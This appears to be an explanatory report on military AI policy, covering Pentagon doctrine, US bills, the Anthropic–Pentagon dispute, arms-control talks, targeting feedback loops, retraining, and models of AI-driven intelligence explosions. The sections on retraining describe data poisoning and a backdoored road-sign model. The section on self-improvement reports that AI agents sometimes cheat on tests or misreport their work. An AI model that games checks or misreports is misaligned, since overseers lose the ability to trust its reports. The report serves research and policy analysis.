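The Pentagon's targeting doctrine covers target lists, which the directive does not. Commanders use doctrine to plan and conduct operations, but may depart from it if they judge that circumstances require it. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of the targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and described it in a June article, which NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

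A new chapter on the future describes a possible shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In the usual terms, people would move from in the loop to on the loop, and possibly out of it. The chapter doesn't authorise anyone to use such systems now.

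The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also says the moral and legal dilemmas require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical. Approving a strike surely is, but the official might not include choosing which 50 targets, out of thousands, to show a commander.

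### Limits that Congress could set

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, leaves the review process to the Pentagon but requires it to notify Congress of waivers. Notification makes it harder for the Pentagon to use waivers routinely in secret, but it comes too late to stop a waiver. The act also created the AI Futures Steering Committee, which deals with more advanced AI.

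The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more for fiscal 2027. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft would write the directive's reviews into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish them with a signature. The draft also gives some content to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to:

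- allow human supervision, and give operators a way to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- provide adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

A drone that works without a radio link could have difficulty meeting these requirements. Its makers might argue that a timer that ends the mission is a method of termination, but a timer doesn't let anyone supervise the drone. The committee is very unlikely to have meant to ban all such drones, because in the same draft it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress would have to settle this in the final wording or leave it to Pentagon lawyers.

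The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement. This would extend the directive's standard from weapons to planning software.

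Several Democrats introduced their own bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to kill without a person's authorisation, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, or to launch nuclear weapons. Requiring authorisation is clearer than requiring "appropriate" judgement, and it would rule out some weapons that the directive permits. The committee instead mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Arms Control Association considers less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

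The draft isn't law. In mid-November the House and Senate still had to negotiate a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and they disagreed about much larger matters such as total spending. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee from January. His proposals are therefore likely to return if they fail this year, though Trump could still veto them.

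### Anthropic's two refusals

Contracts can restrict the armed forces where the law doesn't. Anthropic supplied Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks under terms that ruled out its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

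At the end of February, just before the war against Iran, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems. The designation does more damage than a cancelled contract because it can keep other contractors from using the company's products in Pentagon work.

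Anthropic sued in March. The case went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In California, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures that month. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

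On 27 August Lin struck down the designation before her as unlawful and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quotes her view that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal, and the D.C. Circuit case was still open.

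The ruling didn't oblige the Pentagon to buy anything, and by mid-September most of its classified work had moved to other companies' models. NSPM-11 gives agencies another way to exclude a supplier, ordering them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or change it materially without the government's approval. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

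That policy most clearly applies to a technical "kill switch", such as a remote update that disables a model during an operation. Whether it applies to a contract that forbids certain uses from the start is less clear. A company that publishes its limits before the sale doesn't surprise anyone on the battlefield, but an agency could argue that the contract still lets the company "prevent use".

### Who should decide on lawful uses

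The Pentagon argues that elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier has no authority to add prohibitions. The maker of a jet engine doesn't choose which raids the aircraft may fly. If every supplier could add prohibitions, a commander would need to know the policies of a dozen companies before an operation, and a company's board could change those policies without voters having a say.

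This is a strong argument against letting a company interfere with a system after selling it, but a weaker one for requiring a company to sell for every purpose. A warning that a language model is too unreliable to select targets is similar to an engine maker specifying the temperatures and loads its product can withstand. Anthropic's refusal to assist mass surveillance is different, because a model might do that job very well. The refusal was a moral and political choice about its business. Companies are generally free to make such choices, and the government is free to buy elsewhere.

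"All lawful purposes" also restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wrote the main policy on them and can rewrite it. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the article with Horowitz that the dispute did not settle who sets the limits, and that Congress should set them. A law would answer the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies and make the limits apply to every supplier.

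Rival companies accepted broader terms. xAI reportedly agreed to the "all lawful" standard in full. OpenAI reached a deal just as the government acted against Anthropic, and it published part of the contract. The published text also allows all lawful purposes, but it forbids using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the 2023 directive requires only appropriate human judgement, the clause forbids much less than Anthropic refused to allow.

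OpenAI says that its contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force at the time of signing, so a looser directive would not change its terms. It also says that its models run only in the cloud. That is a practical obstacle, since a drone without a radio link can't reach a model in a distant data centre, but it would not stop a model from choosing targets for weapons that are still connected.

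### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state, such as Russia or the United States, can block a rule that every other member wants. The advantage is that any rule they adopted would have the consent of the states most likely to build the weapons.

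The mandate of the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons was due to end in 2026. At a review conference that finished early on 21 November, members gave the group another two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker, such as a political declaration. Anews quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the agreement a "significant achievement" and saying that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on one.

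Nakamitsu's description is fair as far as procedure goes, because the group's previous task was only to draft possible elements of an instrument. But opponents of a treaty gave up little, since they can still object to binding rules in 2028, or to any particular rule before then.

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposes a binding treaty; prefers existing law and voluntary standards |
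| Russia | Considers existing law sufficient; wants the subject kept within the convention |
| China | Supports banning a narrowly defined class of autonomous weapons |
| Israel | Considers existing law sufficient; opposes new binding rules |
| Ukraine | Is developing more autonomous drones for its defence; has not led calls for a treaty |
| Austria and many other states | Want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest |

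China has proposed a ban, but its position is further from that of the treaty's supporters than it sounds. The ban would cover lethal weapons that nobody can control or stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, the ban would cover hardly anything an army would want. For example, a drone that hunts soldiers for an hour and then shuts down would remain legal.

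Ukraine has a more immediate reason to resist limits on autonomous weapons, because it is under invasion by an enemy that might ignore them. In 2023 its minister for digital technology, Mykhailo Fedorov, called fully autonomous drones a logical and inevitable next step.

The Red Cross has proposed the clearest set of rules. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand and predict, and all those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed in 2021 to:

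- limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
- limit the duration, area and scale of use
- keep the weapons away from civilians
- ensure that people can supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

A ship's missile defence could easily meet these conditions. A drone that hunts tanks in a town for an hour would fail because civilians live there, and one that targets soldiers would be illegal anywhere. The ban on targeting people is simple to state and means that no machine has to recognise surrender. A drone that hunts tanks over an empty field would meet most of the other conditions, but it could fail the last one, on supervision, if it lost its radio link. States that want such drones to keep working despite jamming are therefore likely to resist the supervision rule most.

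In October 2026, 163 states, more than four-fifths of UN members, supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations. Assembly resolutions don't bind member states. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the few that voted against a similar resolution in 2025.

With that many supporters, states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single country has a veto. They did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither treaty. Supporters say such treaties still discourage production and stigmatise the weapons. But Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions extensively since 2022, which suggests that this effect is weak in a major war. The treaty's supporters must choose between strong rules that the main military powers may ignore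 and weaker ones that they might accept.

### Nuclear launch

States have found it easier to agree that people should control nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking them.

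The 2022 promise is broader because it also covers the information that reaches a leader. Suppose an AI warning system reports 200 incoming missiles, leaving a president six minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed, but almost all of the president's information would have come from the system. The 2022 wording would also require people to take part in producing the warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

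The Senate committee's draft would turn part of the American promise into law by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help select nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

Russia has made neither promise. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Sensors would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and lost communications. By most accounts, the system still left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

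## Systems that learn from their own results

Officials approve a weapon or targeting program, but its behaviour can change afterwards. Its own results may alter the data it receives, or engineers may retrain it on footage from the war. Writers call both processes "recursive".

### How a feedback loop forms

When a force sends its drones wherever its software has already found launchers, the number of launchers it records in an area depends on how much it has searched there as well as how many are there.

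The loop is harder to notice if the software also assesses the results of strikes it recommended. Suppose an army carries out 100 such strikes, of which 70 destroy launchers and 30 destroy decoys. If the software assesses damage using the same visual features it used to detect the targets, it may count 27 of the decoys as launchers. The army would then see a success rate of 97% instead of 70%, and would have little reason to look for a fault.

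In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn of this danger. The views are their own, not the university's. They argue that commanders see the effects of an attack through the data systems that informed it, so they infer the outcome instead of observing it. Unless someone keeps checking conditions on the ground, commanders come to justify later decisions with the system's own outputs and may mistake a consistent model for a successful campaign. Checking takes up some of the time the software saved, so a force in a hurry is tempted to skip it.

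Annett and Giordano propose three remedies: points at which a person must approve an escalation, decision logs that auditors can inspect, and validation of adaptive systems before deployment. They offer no experiment or documented case, so the essay describes a plausible risk without showing how common it is. Requiring human approval also won't break the loop if the approving officer sees only the system's own record. They also wrongly state that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in every engagement.

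### A model with two districts

A small model shows how far a feedback loop can drift by chance. Two districts, north and south, have the same enemy activity, and each starts with one recorded detection. Each day one drone flies to one of them, and the probability that it goes north equals the north's share of all past detections. Every visit adds one detection to that district's record.

On the first day, the chance of flying north is 1/2. If the drone flies north, the record becomes two to one in favour of north, and the chance of flying north again is 2/3. The probability of two northern flights in two days is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two southern flights are just as likely, so the probability of one flight in each direction is also 1/3.

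After *n* days, any particular sequence with *k* northern flights has the probability

*k*!(*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. There are *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever the value of *k*. After 99 days, then, no northern flights at all is exactly as likely as 50.

Over a long period, the north's share of the record settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. There is therefore a 20% chance (10% for each district) that one district ends with over 90% of the record, even though nothing distinguishes the two. More flights make this false pattern steadier without correcting it, so it looks better supported.

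Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used this mathematics, known as a Pólya urn, to study software that sends police patrols where it predicts crime. A larger starting record makes a lopsided split less likely. If each district began with ten detections, the chance of either ending with more than 90% of all detections would be less than one in 100,000, but the chance of either ending with more than 60% would still be 37%.

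The model also exaggerates real differences. If patrols find something on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second, as Ensign and colleagues show. At these rates the shift would be very slow, because the record would have to grow about a hundred-billion-fold for the ratio between the districts to shift tenfold. In a war, early luck would matter much more than this effect.

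The drift is faster when a system discards old reports, although doing so is otherwise sensible when searching for vehicles that move. Once a district's last report expires, its share of visits falls to zero and it never gets another. In a simulation that used drug-crime data from Oakland, California, and gradually dropped old records, patrols converged over 1,000 days on one of two neighbourhoods, although its fair share of patrols was 57%.

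Real targeting staffs have other sources and can overrule a map. On the other hand, the enemy in the model never reacts, while real launcher crews who notice drones gathering in the north can move south. Armed forces haven't published the data that would show whether their systems drift like this.

### How to break the loop

A commander could send some patrols at random. If a coin toss decided one flight in ten, the equal districts' shares would eventually return to one-half. But if the new results were simply added to the old record, the record would have to grow about a thousandfold each time the average gap halved.

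Dividing each district's detections by its number of visits is much quicker. In the model, this gives one detection per visit in both districts, however uneven the record is. The random flights are still useful because they guarantee each district about 5% of visits, which keeps both figures up to date.

Ensign and colleagues propose a version that needs no change to the software. The user keeps each detection with a probability equal to the other district's share of flights. After 90 flights north and ten south, the user would keep about 10% of the northern detections and 90% of the southern ones. If each flight had made one detection, that would leave about nine from each district. An army could do this with a commercial product whose code it isn't allowed to alter.

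Reports from sources that cover both districts wherever the drone flies, such as a radio receiver, also help. The table shows the long-run results, assuming the independent reports are accurate and count as much as the drone's detections.

| What goes into the record | Two equal districts | One district has 60% of the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Drone detections only | Any split is equally likely | Busier district gets 100% |
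| Drone detections and independent reports | 50% each | Busier district gets about 65% |
| Drone detections, corrected for visits | 50% each | Busier district gets 60% |

A satellite doesn't count as an independent source if the same software decides where to point it. For damage assessment, a separate team could examine later images from another sensor without knowing what the software had concluded. The team wouldn't have to examine every site. In the example of 100 strikes, 30 of them on decoys, a random check of ten would include at least one decoy about 98% of the time.

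### From combat footage to a new model

Ukraine has described its retraining in the most detail. Video from its drones enters Delta, the shared battle map, and some then goes to a platform called Avengers Labs, where annotators mark and name the objects in each frame. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, and keeps receiving more.

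Engineers rarely build a recognition model from scratch. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that most of the models guiding Ukrainian drones in their final approach were based on free, open-source software. Developers then retrained them on classified combat footage, often for one type of drone and one sector of the front.

They test the result on frames that were not used to train it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine claims that its system finds 70% of enemy targets in real time across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate.

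The last step is to load the new version onto drones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* says that updates to one guidance module, the TFL-1, take minutes to install. Turning new footage into a better model takes longer because it includes labelling and testing, but public accounts from Ukraine and Russia don't give the total time. The American developers who supported the 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles.

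Ukraine now shares its data with allies. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian ministry removes identifying details and delays the release to protect its troops, and that British companies can't download the frames. The delay is prudent, but it means outsiders train on slightly older data. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that the first product is meant to guard a British defence site against "protestors and hostile actors". If it includes a recognition model from the front, that model will have been trained on many images of soldiers and very few of protesters, so its Ukrainian test results will be weak evidence of how well it performs in Britain.

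Russia announced a similar service in October 2026. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that more than 40 organisations have joined, using the same combat video and a common labelling scheme. According to ABC Color's *Rusia crea red neuronal militar para operar drones con inteligencia artificial* (2026), developers upload their results, and the service checks that the files are complete and in the right format. The defence ministry plans to train its own models on the uploaded results. The announcement doesn't mention any check that the labels are correct. If there is none, one developer's labelling mistake could spread to dozens of others.

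In December the analyst Rob Lee said that Russian target recognition still made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

Retraining can also create a feedback loop. If annotators receive only the frames that the current model flagged, the launchers it missed never enter the training data, and the next version will probably miss them too. Sending annotators a random sample of unflagged frames serves the same purpose as sending drones on random patrols.

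### Poisoned data and lost skills

An enemy who knows that a force retrains on combat footage can try to corrupt the footage. This is called data poisoning, and The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* lists it among American planners' concerns. It doesn't necessarily require hacking. For example, an army could drape distinctive striped nets over wrecked lorries for a month, until the opposing force's annotators had labelled hundreds of them as harmless, and then put the same nets on its launchers.

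Attackers can also hide faults in free base models. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University trained a road-sign recogniser that worked normally but read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. Some of the damage remained after they retrained the model on Swedish signs. A developer who retrains a downloaded model to recognise tanks can't assume that the retraining has removed a hidden fault.

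Public video is riskier still, because the enemy can supply some of it. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026) describes a September report by Anthropic that a small, probably freelance Russian team had trained targeting software for attack drones on Ukrainian combat footage collected online. Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each frame came from, comparing sources, and keeping a trusted test set that never leaves their control.

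A retrained model can also lose old skills without enemy interference, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because training changes the same internal numbers that store what the model learned before. Suppose a model detects 95% of launchers in desert and 70% in forest. After a month of training on forest footage, it detects 90% in forest but only 80% in desert. The average has risen from 82.5% to 85%, so the update would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only the average.

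The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training data and report a separate score for each kind of terrain. Ukraine usually tailors models to one sector, so some forgetting is acceptable as long as a unit that moves to another sector also changes its software.

### Tests and legal reviews that go out of date

About 3,000 trials without a failure can support a claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, but strictly speaking only for the version tested. An army that released an update every month would need to run about 100 trials a day, all without a failure, to renew the claim for each version.

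Comparing versions is cheaper. A new version can fail only in cases where the old one failed or where the two behave differently, so under the same conditions:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

If the old version of a system fails in at most one case in 1,000, and the new version's outputs differ from the old one's in at most one case in 1,000, the new version fails in at most two. Testers can measure how often the outputs differ by running both versions on stored, unlabelled video. But the guarantee weakens with each update, and after ten such updates the limit would be 11 failures in 1,000. An update that fixes a serious weakness will also change many outputs, so it needs fresh trials.

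The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. The Pentagon probably cannot apply them to every update. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons, and questions whether it has the data to monitor companies' proprietary systems. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the government has to "write better contracts". According to The Record, he said this because he considers the present contracts ill-suited to software that keeps changing.

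Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews extends them to weapons that a state modifies after approval, but no treaty specifies how much retraining counts as a modification.

An update that only makes the map load faster needs no new legal review, but one that adds "person" to a model that recognised only vehicles does, because it changes whom the weapon can attack. The decision is harder when an update helps the model find more launchers but also makes it flag twice as many timber lorries, because this affects the weapon's ability to distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Lawyers could approve the weapon in advance for certain types of target, certain terrain and a maximum false-alarm rate, and review it again when an update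 falls outside those limits. The reliability of such an approval would depend on the quality of the tests used to support it.

### Learning during a mission

Retraining between missions gives people a chance to inspect the data and test the new version. A weapon that learned during a mission, by adjusting its target profile based on its camera images, would attack using a version that nobody had tested.

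Available drones seem far from this. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in 2025 that people still had to modify and retrain drones' models for new environments. But a mild form of in-flight learning is common. Tracking software often updates its stored picture of a target as the drone approaches, because a lorry looks different at 50 metres than at 500. Sometimes these updates cause the software to track a shadow or a passing car instead. A ban on in-flight learning could outlaw this kind of ordinary guidance unless it covered only learning that changes what a weapon may attack.

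The Red Cross considers learning during use a particular source of unpredictability, and its proposed ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects would probably cover much of this learning. In 2021, France's defence ethics committee advised against lethal weapons that can change their own rules of operation. China's narrow ban also mentions learning that exceeds human expectations.

The United States has no explicit ban on weapons that learn during use, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, reads Directive 3000.09 as requiring new tests whenever machine learning changes a weapon's operating state. A drone that learns something and attacks a minute later can't be retested in between.

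Armies also have practical reasons for caution. An enemy could use decoys to teach a drone something false in mid-flight, and if 100 drones had each learned something different, engineers would have 100 versions to test and repair.

### Code written by AI

Language models also write some of the software around these systems, as well as code for AI research. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, sets rules for this. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* (2026) reports that the instruction covers both national-security systems and ordinary business software.

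*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's instruction encourages developers to use AI but classes the code it produces as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for that code and must put it through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If a coding model is later found to introduce a particular flaw, the Pentagon can then look for every program the model helped to write.

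Developers may enter non-public code only into approved AI services on the Pentagon's own systems. For proprietary software, according to MeriTalk, suppliers must guarantee by contract that they won't use government data to train outside models, and must let officials audit the service.

These rules are sensible, but they depend on reviewers having enough time. If AI helps a team write five times as much code and the hours for review stay the same, reviewers can spend only a fifth as long on each line, and automation bias may make them less critical of code that looks tidy. The instruction also requires review of AI-written tests. This is important because the same misreading of a requirement may appear in both the code and the test, so that faulty code passes. A test written by someone who hasn't seen the code is more likely to expose the error.

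Retraining can change what a launcher detector does without changing its code, so the rules on AI-written code would not cover it. To detect such changes, the Pentagon relies on the instruction's separate requirement to monitor the performance of AI systems continuously while they are in use. Some officials in the government audit of AI projects were unsure whether such monitoring would happen, and six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, KJZZ reports.

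## How AI could speed up its own development

AI companies use language models to write most of their code, including code that trains the next model. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described where such a process might lead. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

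*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that self-improving AI may not lead to an intelligence explosion if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, or if the AI has to wait for something it can't speed up.

Good's argument also starts with a machine that has already overtaken people, whereas today people and models share the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this division of work changed at the company. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 software agents wrote and edited whole files. Many copies of a model can now work in parallel, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.

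Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities contribute to later models, which already happens. Others reserve it for AI research done without people, or for feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a case in between, in which AI does all the work but people approve each step. If they can't follow the AI's reasoning, they may approve whatever it proposes, like an officer who accepts every target nomination.

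### One round of improvement

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to perform as well as the current one but take half the computing power to train. Managers set this goal and decide how many chips the project gets. AI agents then propose 200 changes to the training method, write the code and test each change on a small model.

People step in when an agent gets stuck, cheats on a test or misreports its work. Current systems sometimes do all three, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

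Senior researchers next choose which changes to use in the full-size model. This is difficult because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The full training run can take three months or more. Agents help refine and test the new model, and people decide whether it is safe enough to use inside the company. It can then replace the old agents almost immediately, so the next round starts with better agents.

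Adding more agents can't speed up every part of this process. Agents might design a faster chip, but factories need years to produce new hardware in quantity. Having more agents doesn't by itself shorten a training run. Physical tests also take time. Checking whether a program runs faster can take minutes, but a new drug needs laboratory work and a drone needs test flights. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone, in which the number of chips stays roughly the same.

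### The returns model

The main question is whether research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows. Software efficiency here means how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Suppose AI supplies all the effort.

To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new effort as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which halves the time. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

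2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes only 79% as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much effort as the last, so it takes longer even with twice as many researchers. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
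|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | About 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | About 3 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | About 2 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. If *r* stayed at 1.5, the model would also imply infinitely many doublings within 29 months. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall, but an explosion only requires *r* to stay above 1 long enough to produce significant gains.

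The AI research workforce could start out very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system needs about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI uses all its computers for research, leaving no capacity for customers.

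### How large *r* is

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. If both triple in a year, *r* is 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process. If effort triples each year, *r* would be between 0.4 and 2.1.

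*GATE* (2025), a study of AI and economic growth, cites an estimate of about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Chan and colleagues rely on a later study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Only one of its three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but says laboratories should prepare for an explosion anyway.

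Past progress may also be a poor guide to the future. Computing power grew rapidly during the years these studies cover, and some software improvements bring large gains only on large models, so *r* would be lower than estimated if the number of chips were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if *r* stays at the estimated levels and no other bottleneck appears. Part of that speed comes from their use of an average from Ho and Whitfill's data, which implies that doubling the number of researchers working at once makes research about 2.6 times as fast. That figure is surprisingly high, as economists usually assume the speed at most doubles because people duplicate one another's work. If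 the speed exactly doubled, as in the model above, and *r* were the same, a tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on *r* than on this figure.

### What the model leaves out

AI doesn't yet supply all the effort in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops a simpler model's assumption that it does, and separates two kinds of progress. Greater capability lets AI do more kinds of research task, while greater efficiency yields more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. The simpler model treats the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, at research.

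If AI labour were unlimited for the tasks that AI can do, the remaining tasks would limit how much faster research could go. The table gives this limit for two cases. In one, research needs every task in fixed proportions. In the other, extra work on one task can partly make up for too little work on another, to the degree that Tadepalli assumes.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Greatest speed-up, fixed proportions | Greatest speed-up, partly interchangeable tasks |
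|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |

An explosion therefore needs AI to keep improving in both capability and efficiency. If capability stops improving, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same chips across them.

Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above the threshold of 1, but both ranges extend well below it. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so the 49% is not a forecast.

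Those chips could be a serious limit. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Chan and colleagues accept that an explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody has shown whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at making these predictions.

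Long training runs set another limit. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that equations like the returns model treat improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in rounds. Suppose every doubling needs a new three-month training run. With *r* at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, the fourth doubling would take three months and no later one could be shorter. Efficiency would still grow 16-fold a year, but the pace would stop rising. Laboratories could avoid this limit if each run brought a larger gain, or if they kept improving a model between runs.

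Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used in training, and AI removes almost all the computation needed for one of them. The total falls by almost half, then stays there until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They also think AI progress may accelerate in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, before it does in less tidy work.

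### What the laboratories report

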